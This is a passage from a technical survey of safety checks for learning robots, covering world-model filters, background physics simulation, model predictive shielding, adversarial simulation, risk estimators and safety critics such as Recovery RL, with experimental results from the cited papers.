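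They also checked whether the certain region contains only accurate predictions. For the first five models from one CartPole run, they tried 32 actions in each state of two grids of 81 by 81 states. Every prediction in the certain region was accurate to within 0.01, but so were many predictions outside it. In this test, the estimate of ignorance therefore caused false alarms but no missed hazards. The real system hadn't changed since the data were collected, so this didn't test the case where the networks agree on a wrong answer.

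### World models from camera images

The methods so far take positions and speeds as input. A robot that works with unfamiliar objects often has only camera images, which contain far too many numbers for the models those methods use. A *world model* compresses the images into a shorter list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how each action changes it. Engineers can then train a safety value function on these predictions, using the same kind of recursive calculation as in reachability. If the value of the predicted next latent state is too low, the backup policy takes over.

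This extends the check to hazards that are hard to describe in equations, such as knocking over a vase. But the value function learns from the world model's predictions, so it also learns their errors. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) examines the effects of these errors.

Researchers trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone that made the car move 1.5 times as fast. Two existing methods missed this hazard, and the car crashed with each. UNISafe treats latent states as unsafe if an ensemble of networks disagrees about them, but the disagreement stayed low inside the zone. ACoFi adjusts its threshold when the value function is inconsistent with its own training target. It failed because the function was consistent with the inaccurate world model.

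Cao and Bansal instead measure the error directly. At every step, they compare the latent state that the model predicted with the one it calculates from the new camera image:

eₜ = ‖zₜ − ẑₜ‖

The computer uses recent errors to choose a radius around the next prediction, then searches within it for the latent state with the lowest safety value. The check uses this value, so it becomes stricter when the model has recently been wrong. In the robot arm tests, the algorithm aimed for a radius that was too small in about one step out of five. It lowered the accepted error rate by 0.04 after each such step, which made the next radius larger, and raised the rate by 0.01 after any other step. A fixed upper limit on the radius kept the search from moving too far from realistic states. In the slippery zone, the measured error rose sharply and the car turned away in time.

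The researchers then simulated an arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. They trained the world model on 3,000 scripted runs, 1,286 of which failed. In addition to the model's natural errors, they created others by changing the length of its time steps or delaying the camera images. With natural errors alone, their method had the fewest failures and a similar success rate to the other methods. With the additional errors, it had the highest success rate, but UNISafe had fewer failures.

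UNISafe achieved this mainly through false alarms. In this more complex task, the networks disagreed so often that the backup policy kept taking over and the arm stalled. This disagreement is the same measure of ignorance that missed hazards on the car. Cao and Bansal's method also left more runs unfinished when the errors were larger, partly because the task policy had never learned to resume after an intervention.

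The last test used a real robot arm that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The world model learned from 350 successful and 150 failed throws that people had made by remote control. In 480 runs, the researchers replayed recorded movements with four different checks and counted how many failed throws each check prevented and how many successful ones it allowed.

All the checks prevented many failures when conditions matched the training data. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe and the new method usually detected the hazard, but ACoFi and LatentSafe, which cannot adapt, mostly missed it. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, the best older method prevented half as many failures as the new one. The replays made the test repeatable, but the arm did not have to continue its task after an intervention, so it could not stall as it had in simulation.

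Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the chosen radius. With the settings used for the real arm, there is a 75% guaranteed probability that the error exceeds the radius in at most 45% of steps, plus a term that shrinks as the run gets longer. For a ten-second run at 15 steps per second, the total limit is 56%. The proof doesn't limit the probability of failure. The method also reacts only after an error has appeared, so it cannot help if the first wrong prediction leads straight into an unviable state.

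### Hazards that the compression removes

A safety check may fail even if the world model predicts latent states perfectly, because compressing observations into those states can remove information about the hazard. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, studied this with a ball in a simulated maze. The ball's position and speed were always available, but a block in its path was visible only in the camera images.

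If two scenes have the same latent state, the check must make the same decision in both. Suppose ten recorded actions look almost identical after compression, and nine are safe while one leads to a collision. A check that treats them alike can reject the dangerous action only by rejecting the nine safe ones too. Mootz and colleagues group similar latent states and actions, and define the *overlap* as the share of safe actions that fall in groups that also contain a hazard. They prove that any check that makes one decision per group must reject at least this share of safe actions to reject every recorded hazard.

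The experiment compared three encoders for compressing the images. One learned only to predict future latent states, another also learned from labels for safe and dangerous actions, and a separate encoder learned from the labels alone. The overlap was 96 to 97% for the prediction-only encoder, 94 to 96% for the combined one and 44 to 46% for the label-only one.

The researchers then trained a classifier on each latent state. Classifiers can make finer distinctions than the groups, so they don't have to reject as many actions as the overlap suggests. The researchers set each threshold at the eleventh-lowest risk score among 598 hazards, each taken from a different recorded episode. A new hazard from the same source has at most a 2% chance of being approved. This procedure, called *conformal calibration*, limits missed hazards even if the classifier is poor, but a poor classifier will usually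 cause more false alarms.

| What the encoder learned from | All hazards missed | Hazards caused by the block missed | Safe actions rejected | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| Prediction and safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Safety labels only, in a separate encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

All three checks missed about 2% of hazards, as intended. The rate was much higher for the block, but the average did not show this because walls caused most of the hazards and the ball's position was enough to detect those. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the prediction-only encoder produced almost identical latent states. The check that used this encoder never distinguished the dangerous scene from the safe one, while the check with the separate encoder did in 86% of pairs. Designers who measure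 only the overall rate of missed hazards can therefore overlook an entire type of hazard.

The last column comes from a test in which a planner chose the actions. Without any check, the planner also reached 72% of reachable goals, but 48% of all runs ended in a collision. The check with the separate encoder reduced collisions to 7%. The other two checks reduced them further, to 4% and 1%, but they often stopped the ball altogether. The 2% limit does not formally apply here because the researchers calibrated it on random actions, and a planner may choose different ones.

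These figures come from one simulated maze and one world model, so they may not hold elsewhere. The data would also be hard to collect on a real robot, because about 30,000 of the 180,000 random actions in the recordings (16.8%) were hazards.

### Training a policy inside a video model

Some researchers use a world model to train the task policy instead of checking its actions. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. This policy practises inside a world model that generates video of the predicted results of the robot's movements. One network scores the policy's progress in the predicted images, and another, the safety head, estimates the probability that the robot will touch an obstacle in each of the next eight steps.

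For each practice run, the algorithm averages the 16 highest contact probabilities. If this average exceeds 0.2 across a group of runs, the algorithm gives safety more weight in the next update. Otherwise, it gives safety less weight. The policy can practise dangerous movements without damaging anything, but the final system has no separate check on its actions.

The world model and the safety head learned from 1,500 simulated runs for each group of four tasks, half of which included a collision. Across 16 simulated tasks, the robot completed the task without touching an obstacle in 53% of attempts, up from 39% before this training. SafeVLA, a method that learns under safety constraints without a world model, reached 45%. When the obstacles were in new places, the two methods were practically equal, at 49.6% and 49.5%.

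The difference was larger on real Franka arms. In five tasks with ten attempts each, *SafeDojo* succeeded without contact in 70% of attempts, compared with 36% for SafeVLA and 10% for the original policy. The researchers adapted their system to the real robots with 50 collision-free demonstrations per task, so none of its examples of danger came from a real robot. But each method had only 50 attempts, and the obstacle was always a box in the robot's path.

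The trained policy still touched an obstacle in about 27% of runs across the 16 simulated tasks. AEGIS, which adds a barrier-function check to the original policy, did so in about 18% of runs, partly because it often kept the robot from completing the task. AEGIS completed 32% of tasks, compared with 65% for *SafeDojo*.

The researchers tested the safety head separately on predicted images. Given a random step with contact and a random step without, it scores the one with contact higher 91 to 97% of the time, depending on the group of tasks. It therefore ranks steps well, but the researchers did not report the rates of missed hazards and false alarms, which would depend on a threshold. The remaining collisions are hazards that the system as a whole missed, and the safety head, the video model or the policy's training could have caused them.

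Another experiment, on a single task, suggests that longer predictions are not always better. The researchers gave the networks that score progress and safety the predicted future states as well as the current latent state and the planned movements. The rate of success without contact rose from 48% to 50%, but the robot completed the task less often overall. When the networks received only the predicted states, the rate of success without contact fell to 36%. The researchers suspect that accumulated prediction errors made the scores less reliable, even though the video model had learned from hundreds of collisions in the same simulator.

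## Simulating the consequences before acting

A learned model is least reliable where the robot has little experience. A physics simulator doesn't have this weakness, because engineers build it from the laws of mechanics and the shapes and masses of the objects involved. They also add the robot's surroundings, such as the table, the monitor and the second arm, and the simulator calculates whether any of them touch.

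Researchers usually train a policy in a simulator and then let the finished policy control a real robot on its own. A *background simulation* instead runs while the robot works. Before each action, the computer copies the current state into the simulator and tries the action there. This can protect the robot even if its policy has learned nothing yet, whereas a robot that is only trained in a simulator depends on what its policy has learned to keep it safe.

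### One decision, step by step

In the method that Kiemel and colleagues used for their arm, each decision goes as follows:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The simulator carries out this action for one time step.
3. Still in the simulator, the backup policy takes over and controls the arm for N more steps.
4. If nothing collides during these N + 1 steps, the arm executes the proposed action.
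5. If something collides, the arm executes the backup policy's action instead.

This method tests only the continuation that the backup policy would produce, whereas a predictive safety filter searches through many possible plans. Any physics engine can run the test, and the computing time grows roughly in proportion to N, rather than exponentially with the number of joints as it does for a reachability grid.

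If the cart accelerates when it is 1.25 m from the wall, it crashes 0.69 s after it starts braking. A simulation with N = 5 covers only 0.5 s of braking, so it misses the crash and the system allows the acceleration. With N = 7, the simulation reaches the crash and the system rejects the acceleration.

### Why the last approved plan is enough

The simulation tests the proposed action followed by the backup policy. If it finds a collision, the arm switches to the backup policy immediately, without taking the proposed action. This simulation didn't test that immediate switch, but an earlier one did.

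*Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors* (Kiemel and Kröger, 2021) uses this fact to prevent all collisions when the obstacles are stationary. Its backup policy brakes every joint to a standstill, and the simulation always runs until the arm has stopped. The argument is by induction, as for a predictive safety filter. The arm starts at rest, where standing still is a safe plan. Each approved action comes with a new safe plan, which is the braking movement just simulated. If an action is rejected, the arm follows the rest of the previous plan.

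The arm therefore has a safe plan at every step, whatever the task policy proposes. For this to hold, the arm must start in a safe state and the simulation must match reality. The backup policy must also be deterministic, so that it repeats the simulated movement exactly. The plan must end in a state that stays safe. Stopping is enough if nothing else moves and the robot can't fall over.

If the plan stops after N steps without reaching such a state, the argument fails. Each rejection uses up one step of the old plan, so after N rejections in a row the plan has no steps left. Kiemel therefore requires the simulation to approve a proposal at least once every N + 1 steps. With N = 2, for example, the arm can follow the backup policy for two steps after an approved action. If the simulation also rejects the third proposal, the backup policy makes movements that no simulation has approved.

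### Braking to a standstill

Kiemel and Kröger calculate the fastest braking movement that the joints' limits allow, because a shorter movement takes less time to simulate. The simulator measures the distance between selected pairs of objects, such as the two hands or the forearm and the table, and rejects the proposed action if any distance falls below a safety margin. It can also calculate the torque in each joint, which depends on the weight and movement of the whole arm and would be hard work to limit with hand-written rules.

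In Kiemel's simulated experiments, one to three industrial arms or the upper body of ARMAR-6, a humanoid robot with 17 controlled joints, had to reach random target points. The margin was 1 cm. No robot collided in 900 eight-second runs per task, either with random actions or after training. The closest approach was 0.21 cm, so a much smaller margin might not have been enough. Part of the margin was lost because the check used planned positions, and the simulated robot lagged slightly behind its plan. The check also ran a hundred times per second, and a hand moving at 1 m/s travels 1 cm between two checks.

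The check also affected what the robots learned. The table shows the results for ARMAR-6 when each hand had its own target:

| When the check was active | Targets reached per second | Runs with a collision | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.32 | 64.8% | – |
| Only after training | 1.86 | 0% | 23.0% |
| During and after training | 2.01 | 0% | 9.1% |

A policy trained with the check learned to propose fewer actions that the check would reject. When the reward depended on the planned positions instead of the delayed actual ones, the robot reached 2.20 targets per second, almost as many as without a check.

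Kiemel also tested torque limits, after lowering the permitted torque by 40% to make violations more common. When the simulation checked only for collisions, a single arm exceeded the lower limits in 52% of runs and a pair of arms in 84%. When it also checked torque, there were no violations, but the pair reached 0.77 targets per second instead of 1.05.

These checks are fast enough for a real robot. The computer prepares each decision during the preceding time step, so it has a tenth of a second to finish. In the slowest of 100 runs, it used 12% of that time for one arm with collision checks and 53% for the humanoid with collision and torque checks.

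In a test with a real robot arm, Kiemel turned a monitor so that it blocked the way to a target. The task policy had trained with the monitor in its old position and still moved the arm towards the target. But the simulation contained the monitor's new position, so the arm braked before hitting the screen. A background simulation can therefore protect a robot in a changed room without retraining, as long as the simulation is updated to match the room.

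### Training a policy to evade

A stationary arm is not safe if a ball is flying at it. For moving obstacles, Kiemel and colleagues therefore trained a neural network as the backup policy. They did this before any training on a task, and the network had no information about targets. Its reward at each step was

R = α·R_moving + β·R_static + γ·R_self + R_end

The first three terms depend on the arm's smallest distance from a moving obstacle, a stationary obstacle and itself, respectively. Each term grows with the distance up to a threshold and then stays constant, so moving farther away than necessary earns no extra reward. R_end is a bonus for finishing the episode without a collision. The reward is never negative, because the network might otherwise learn to collide early to avoid further penalties.

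The backup policy has to take over in whatever state the task policy has created, possibly in the middle of a fast movement. Each training episode therefore started with random joint positions, speeds and accelerations, excluding only combinations that exceeded the joints' limits or began with a collision. Episodes ended after two seconds or at the first collision.

The researchers used three simulated environments. In the *space* environment, a model space station and an asteroid circle the arm on fixed orbits. In the *ball* environment, balls fly at the arm from random directions, each aimed at a position the arm could occupy. In the *human* environment, a simulated person beside the arm reaches for random points and ignores the robot.

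Training raised the share of episodes in which the network avoided a collision from 38–51%, depending on the environment, to 91–94%. It could not reach 100% because some of the random starting states made a collision unavoidable. In another test, the arm started from states in which the backup policy could avoid a collision for two seconds, and the policy stayed in control from then on. In the space and human environments, it avoided collisions for more than 40,000 seconds on average. It had learned to move the arm to a place that the obstacles don't reach. No such place exists in the ball environment, where the arm collided after 85 seconds on average.

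### Three ways to fail

Kiemel and colleagues identify three reasons why a collision can happen despite a background simulation. The arm may start in a state from which the backup policy can't avoid a collision. The horizon may be too short, as it was for the cart with N = 5. Or the environment may develop differently from the simulation. For example, when a ball has missed the arm, the simulator has to generate the next ball, and the real one will come from another direction.

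The researchers excluded the first cause by giving the arm random actions and starting only from states in which the backup policy could avoid a collision for three seconds. They excluded the third by repeating the ball and human experiments in predictable versions, in which the simulation matched what actually happened. The table shows the average time in seconds until a collision. The last column gives the results with braking as the backup, where the simulation ran until the arm stopped, which took 0.29 s on average.

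| Environment | N = 0 | N = 1 (0.1 s) | N = 5 (0.5 s) | N = 20 (2 s) | N = 30 (3 s) | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 2.7 | 6.8 | 170 | over 2,000 | over 2,000 | 13.9 |
| Ball | 3.6 | 10.4 | 64 | 160 | 116 | 21.3 |
| Ball, predictable | 3.8 | 10.9 | 69 | 165 | 182 | – |
| Human | 3.7 | 11.1 | 63 | 72 | 65 | 31.9 |
| Human, predictable | 3.7 | 11.3 | 701 | over 2,000 | over 2,000 | – |

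With N = 0, the simulation covers only the proposed action. In the space environment, the first collision came after 2.6 s when no actions were checked. Checking with N = 0 replaced 4.3% of actions but hardly delayed the first collision. The arm usually can't avoid a collision that is less than a tenth of a second away.

In the space environment, lengthening the simulation from N = 5 to N = 20 increased the time until a collision more than tenfold, while the adjustment rate stayed at 7.5%. The hazards that only the longer simulation found were too rare to change the rate noticeably.

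In the human environment, a longer horizon stopped helping because the person's movements were unpredictable. With N = 20, the arm collided after 72 seconds on average, compared with more than 2,000 when the simulated person moved exactly like the "real" one. In 13% of cases, the arm hit the table or itself rather than the person, which never happened in the predictable version with the same horizon. The backup policy responds to the person's position, so if the person moves differently than in the simulation, the arm's evasive movement also differs from the one the simulator checked.

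Unpredictability mattered much less in the ball environment, where results with N = 20 were almost the same in both versions. Even with perfect predictions, the arm eventually collided, because no position is permanently safe and an evasive movement can leave the arm badly placed to avoid a ball that arrives after the simulation ends. With N = 30, the simulation included more invented balls, the adjustment rate rose from 7.1% to 8.4%, and the arm collided sooner than with N = 20.

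Surprisingly, the arm lasted longer with random actions and a two-second check (160 seconds) than under the backup policy alone (85 seconds). The starting states differed slightly, but the check is a likely reason, because it tests actions the backup policy would not choose. When the backup policy is about to fail, a random action sometimes leads to a state from which it succeeds, and the simulation then approves that action.

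Braking did worse than the trained backup policy with N = 5 in all three environments, and every remaining collision involved a moving obstacle. It also replaced more actions, between 7.1 and 9.7%. But it did better than the trained policy with N = 1, so braking may be the better choice when the computer has time for only a very short simulation. Kiemel suggests having the arm evade first and then brake.

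The long simulations have a practical drawback. The next table shows the average computing time as a percentage of the duration of the movement, on a desktop processor from 2018:

| Horizon | Space | Ball | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 0 | 38% | 27% | 57% |
| N = 1 | 48% | 42% | 89% |
| N = 5 | 119% | 119% | 205% |
| N = 20 | 235% | 239% | 474% |
| N = 30 | 303% | 290% | 673% |

With N = 20 in the space environment, the computer needed 0.235 s for each decision, but a real arm would have needed each one within 0.1 s. The experiment was possible only because the arm was simulated, and the simulation could pause while the computer worked. On this processor, even the half-second horizon would have been too slow for a real arm. For this reason, and because of the random obstacles, Kiemel and colleagues also trained networks to estimate the result of such simulations.

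### Approving only a safe arrival

Kiemel's check for moving obstacles approves an action if the simulation finds no collision within the horizon. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, requires more. The backup policy must bring the simulated robot into a set of permanently safe states within the horizon, without a failure on the way. Bastani calls a state from which it can do this *recoverable*:

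x₀ is recoverable if, for some t < N, x_t ∈ X_inv and xᵢ ∈ X_safe for every i ≤ t

The backup policy produces the states x₀, x₁, …. X_safe contains all states without a failure, and X_inv contains the states in which a known controller can keep the robot safe forever. If the task policy's action leads to a recoverable state, the robot executes that action. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over.

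As with a predictive safety filter, a horizon that is too short then causes false alarms instead of missed hazards. A simulation that takes too long is also less dangerous, because the computer can stop it and treat the state as unrecoverable.

A robot arm can stop, but many robots have to balance. Bastani therefore splits the backup policy into two parts. A recovery policy, which can be a neural network, brings the robot close to a resting position, and a simple feedback controller holds it there. The computer calculates in advance a region around the resting position that the robot will not leave while this controller is running.

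Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart that had to move to the right while keeping a pole within about 9° of vertical. The task policy had trained on runs of 200 steps and was safe in runs of that length even without the check. When Bastani extended the runs to 1,000 steps, almost every state the unchecked policy visited broke the limit. With the check, every state stayed within the limit at both run lengths. The cart covered less distance with the check than without it. Without the recovery policy, the cart hardly moved, because the check kept it in the region that the feedback controller could handle.

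The proof assumes that the simulation is exact and that nothing random affects the system. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to random disturbances. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) replaces the simulator with a learned model that also estimates how uncertain its predictions are. A state then counts as recoverable if the backup policy has a high probability of returning the system to the safe set, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of those uncertainty estimates.

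Kiemel proposes a similar requirement for an arm among moving obstacles. The arm could take an action only if the simulated evasive movement ends with the arm at rest in an area that no obstacle enters. This would rule out collisions in the space environment, where the orbits are fixed. In the ball environment, the check would reject every action, because no such area exists.

### Simulating an adversary

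A single simulation of a random environment shows only one possible future. If an action leads to a collision in 2% of futures, one simulation has a 98% chance of missing the danger. A hundred simulations would have an 87% chance of including at least one collision, but running them one after another in the human environment, with N = 20, would take Kiemel's processor more than 40 seconds per decision.

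Another option is to simulate only the worst future. *MAGICS* (2024) trains two policies against each other. One controls the robot and is trained to avoid failure, while the other controls the disturbance, such as an opponent or a push, and is trained to cause failure. A third network learns to estimate how close the robot comes to failure when both policies act optimally. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability solves the same game on a grid, but *MAGICS* uses neural networks, so it can handle more variables.

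*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses this method for two robots that play a touchdown game. The networks receive 62 numbers describing the positions and movements of both robots, far too many for a grid. During play, the safety filter simulates the worst action the opponent could take before it decides whether to allow the robot's intended action. The researchers train the robot's backup policy against such an opponent beforehand, without reference to the game's objective.

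The protection depends on how good the simulated opponent is. *MAGICS* provably converges to a local solution of the game, where neither side can improve by changing its behaviour slightly, but a completely different attack might still succeed. An older method called ISAACS reduces this risk by updating the opponent more often than the robot's controller. It also keeps a ranking of past opponents, so the controller doesn't specialise in defending against the latest one.

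Engineers must also limit what the opponent may do, and choosing this limit is as difficult as choosing a margin for disturbances in a physical model. In ISAACS, they set it by hand. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) derives it from recorded data instead. Its method, LUCID, runs the game inside a world model and lets the opponent shift the model's predictions only within a range calibrated on that data. This makes the choice less arbitrary, but a kind of disturbance missing from the recordings can still exceed the range.

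### When the simulator is wrong

All these methods assume that the simulator is accurate, or at least that its errors stay within a known range. Kiemel's arm with a ball on a moving plate deviated further from its planned path in reality than in simulation, which Kiemel attributes to slight differences between the movements of the real ball and the simulated one. The network had trained with randomly varied properties of the simulated ball, and it could still balance balls of different sizes, masses and materials on the real arm.

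*Domain randomisation* means varying the simulator's parameters during training. It prepares a policy for errors in the varied parameters, as long as the true values lie within the chosen range. If the cart trains with brakes that slow it at between 1.8 and 2 m/s², it has to learn to brake early enough for the weakest brakes.

Allowing for weaker brakes can sometimes compensate for an effect the simulator leaves out, but not reliably. If the real brakes manage 2 m/s² but take 0.05 s to engage, the cart needs 1.10 m to stop from 2 m/s. A cart that allows for brakes of 1.8 m/s² leaves 1.11 m, so it stops in time. From 1 m/s, however, the delayed brakes need 0.30 m, and the same cart leaves only 0.28 m. The engineer would have to know about the delay and add it to the simulator.

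Randomisation during training doesn't correct a background simulation, because each simulation uses one set of values. If the simulated brakes slow the cart at 2 m/s², coasting at 1.25 m from the wall appears safe, but a cart whose brakes manage only 1.8 m/s² then hits the wall. The computer has to simulate several values or the worst one to cover the whole range, which leads to more false alarms.

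Kiemel and Kröger recommend measuring the masses of the robot's parts more precisely and leaving a margin in distance and torque for the remaining error. Margins work well for small errors in the position of a known object, but an object missing from the simulation has no margin around it. Kiemel and Kröger assume that the position and shape of every obstacle are known.

The experiments with moving obstacles have not yet fully tested this. When Kiemel and colleagues tried their method on a real arm, the space station and the asteroid existed only in the computer and moved exactly as they had during training. The arm also used a trained risk estimator instead of a background simulation. The test showed that a real arm can make the evasive movements in time, but it didn't use cameras to locate an approaching object.

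### What faster simulators change

Kiemel used PyBullet, a physics engine that runs on an ordinary processor. Many newer simulators run on graphics processors, which can simulate thousands of robots at once. *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for Soccer skills* (2025) cites training speeds 100 to 1,000 times those of simulators such as PyBullet. According to *Isaac Lab* (2025), the first simulator to run the entire training process on one graphics processor cut training times from days to hours.

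A backup policy that takes hours to train instead of days is easier to improve. Faster training also helps engineers find errors in the simulator sooner. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) reports transferring policies from simulation to six robot platforms in less than eight weeks, and describes a cycle in which engineers try a policy on the robot, adjust the simulation and train again. But the engineers find each error by watching a real robot behave differently from the simulated one, which could mean a harmless dropped ball or a collision that causes damage.

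Checks before each action gain less speed than these figures suggest. *EvoRL* (2025) explains that graphics processors gain their speed mainly by running many simulations in parallel. This would suit a check that simulates a hundred possible futures at once, but it helps much less with a single simulation of 20 steps, because each step needs the result of the one before.

*UniLab* (2026) notes that graphics processors are good at regular calculations of a fixed size, but that changing contacts and collision handling require more specialised engineering. According to *Booster Gym* (2025), the physics engine in one widely used simulator also estimates contact forces less accurately. A check that only has to keep an arm away from a table can tolerate this error because it needs distances, not forces, but the error matters more for a robot that has to press on a door handle without breaking it.

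With enough parallel simulations, a computer could estimate the risk of an action in the human environment instead of using one guess about where the person will reach. The estimate would still depend on how the simulated people move. Kiemel's simulated person ignores the robot, but a real person may step back or reach out to stop it.

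## Risk estimators trained on collected data

Engineers can run many simulations in advance, record which ones end in failure, and train a neural network to predict the outcome, instead of simulating each action just before the robot carries it out. The recordings can also come from a real robot, so this works even without a simulator or a dynamics model. The resulting *risk estimator* takes a state, and usually a proposed action, and outputs a risk.

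Engineers can train a risk estimator by labeling each recorded rollout according to whether a failure followed, or by using a recursive rule from reinforcement learning that works with single steps.

### Learning from labelled rollouts

Kiemel and colleagues produced their labels in simulation. For each example, the computer put the arm and the obstacles in a random state, carried out a random action and let the backup policy control the arm for 20 more steps. The label c was 1 if anything collided during these 21 steps and 0 otherwise. The network learned to predict c by minimising the binary cross-entropy

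L = −c·ln p − (1 − c)·ln(1 − p)

where p is the network's output, between 0 and 1. Confident mistakes are expensive. If a collision follows, an output of 0.01 costs 4.6, while an output of 0.5 costs only 0.7.

The network can learn probabilities even though every label is 0 or 1. If the cart coasts at 1.25 m from the wall and the track is wet in one run out of fifty, 2% of the labels for this action are 1. The average loss is then −0.02·ln p − 0.98·ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.02, the true risk.

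Labels are harder to assign without a fixed horizon. Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, point out that it is difficult to judge whether an action is safe, because this would mean that it never leads to a failure. They therefore train a classifier to distinguish steps in failed runs from steps drawn at random from all runs. The risk follows from the classifier's output F:

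p = F / (1 − F)

For an action that ends in failure a quarter of the time, F is 0.2. On four simulated robots, this method performed about as well as the model-based method of Thomas and colleagues, and better than other methods without a dynamics model. But it treats every step of a failed run as an example of danger, so if most early runs end in a crash, the classifier also gives high scores to harmless steps long before the crash. With a horizon of two seconds, only steps in the last two seconds before a crash receive the label 1.

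### Risk networks for a moving arm

Kiemel and colleagues compared two kinds of network. The *state-action* network receives the current state and the proposed action. The *state-based* network receives only a state, which can be the current one or the next one. With the current state, the check often triggers too late, when the arm is already in danger. Using the next state works better. The computer can calculate the arm's part of that state from the proposed action, but it has to forecast where the obstacles will be.

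With an accurate forecast, the state-based network gave the longest average time until a collision in all three environments, for any given adjustment rate. The researchers then trained the arm on the reaching task in the space environment, with a threshold that initially replaced 16.5% of actions. The trained arm collided after 1,647 seconds with the state-based network and after 428 seconds with the state-action network. In the other two environments, the results after training were similar. However, the simulation provided the obstacles' exact next positions, which a real robot would have to estimate from its sensors.

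In the human environment, as in the ball environment, a stricter threshold made the arm safer but slower. With the state-action network, it raised the average time until a collision from 96 to 191 seconds, but reduced the number of targets the arm reached per second from 0.79 to 0.49.

The networks' main advantage over a background simulation is speed. All their computing took 9 to 19% of the duration of the movement, whereas a two-second simulation took more than twice as long as the movement. The networks take the same time for any horizon because the long rollouts happen before training. But the check then depends on the network's accuracy as well as the simulator's.

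The researchers also compared the state-action network with the distance rule of Pham and colleagues. They simplified the space environment to limit the number of constraints in the quadratic program. They removed the table, ignored the arm's collisions with itself, and represented the obstacles and the arm's tip as spheres.

| | Distance rule | Risk network |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained arm: actions replaced | 12.3% | 7.1% |
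| Untrained arm: time until a collision | 36 s | 855 s |
| Trained arm: time until a collision | 2,217 s | 4,325 s |
| Trained arm: targets per second | 0.70 | 0.82 |

The network did better on every measure. This is to be expected with moving obstacles, because the distance rule can leave the arm with no permitted action, while the network's labels show whether an evasive movement succeeded. But the network had learned from simulated collisions with the same two objects on the same orbits. The distance rule needs no collision data and would work immediately with a new obstacle if the robot could locate it.

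The same networks worked for a second task, in which the arm had to drop balls into moving basketball hoops. In the human environment, the untrained arm averaged 1,258 seconds without a collision, and the trained arm more than 20,000. An arm that acted randomly and used a single two-second simulation had lasted 72 seconds there. A network trained on many movements of the simulated person can account for their variety, although a stricter threshold may explain part of the difference.

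### Safety critics

A *safety critic* is a risk estimator that learns from single steps. It uses the recursion

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c)·γ·E[Q(s′, a′)]

Q(s, a) is the estimated risk of taking action a in state s. The number c is 1 if s is a failure state and 0 otherwise. The next state is s′, and a′ is the action the current policy takes there. E is the average over all possible next states and actions. The discount factor γ can differ from the one used for rewards.

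If s is a failure, Q is 1 and the episode ends, so the factor (1 − c) removes the term for future risk. In any other state, Q is γ times the average risk at the next step. During training, the algorithm calculates the right-hand side using the network's own estimate for the next step, then adjusts the network to bring Q(s, a) closer to the result. The critic first learns to recognise the last step before a crash, then the step before that, and so on.

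A critic that learns from its own estimates for the next step can use each recorded step by itself, even if the step comes from an older policy or an interrupted run. But errors in those estimates spread to the estimates for earlier steps. At first, the estimates come from a network with random weights, so an untrained critic gives no protection.

Q is therefore a discounted risk, like that of Geibel and Wysotzki, and it can be low even when failure is certain. With γ = 0.9, a failure that is certain to happen in ten steps scores only 0.35, so a threshold of 0.4 allows the action. The score first exceeds the threshold when failure is eight steps away, which is too late for a robot that needs ten steps to stop.

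In general, a check with the threshold ε can detect a certain failure only if it is at most

ln ε / ln γ

steps away. The discount factor and the threshold together therefore act as a horizon. Raising γ to 0.99 gives the same threshold of 0.4 a horizon of 91 steps, but the critic then has to carry information back through many more updates.

### Recovery RL

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan et al., 2020) used a safety critic to estimate the risk of each action. The task policy learned to earn rewards while keeping the estimated risk below a limit. The robot also rejected any action whose estimated risk was above that limit and drew new ones from the same policy until one passed.

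*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) adds a separate backup policy, which takes over when Q exceeds the threshold and chooses actions that minimize Q. The task policy can then focus on maximizing its reward. The critic and the backup policy learn from recorded failures before the task policy starts, and all three continue to learn afterwards.

When the backup policy replaces an action that the task policy proposed, the algorithm stores the result as if the proposed action had caused it. For example, if the task policy proposes to accelerate and the backup policy brakes, the task policy learns that proposing to accelerate in this state only slows the robot down. Without this relabelling, the robot hardly ever completed its task in a simulation where a gripper had to lift one block without toppling the others.

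That was one of six simulated tasks. Another was similar but had a second arm moving through the workspace, and the other four were navigation tasks, one of which used only camera images. The researchers compared *Recovery RL* with an algorithm that ignored safety and five that combined safety and reward in a single policy. They measured the number of successes divided by the number of failures, with 1 added to each. *Recovery RL*'s ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method, depending on the task. The ratio accounts for some robots doing more work than others, but it doesn't show how much damage they cause. For example, 10 successes with one failure give the same ratio as 1,000 successes with 181 failures.

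Thananjeyan and colleagues also trained a real surgical robot, the da Vinci Research Kit, to bring the tip of its instrument within 2 mm of a target without touching printed obstacles, using images from an overhead camera. *Recovery RL* achieved about three times the ratio of successes to constraint violations of the next best method. However, the experiment had only three training runs per method and compared *Recovery RL* with only two alternatives, one of which ignored safety.

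The researchers recorded whether the backup policy was already in control when a failure happened:

| Task | Share of failures with the backup policy in control |
|---|---|
| Maze | 83–86% |
| Lifting a block | 95–98% |
| Lifting a block beside a moving arm | 27–55% |
| Maze from camera images | 58–72% |
| Real surgical robot | 0% |

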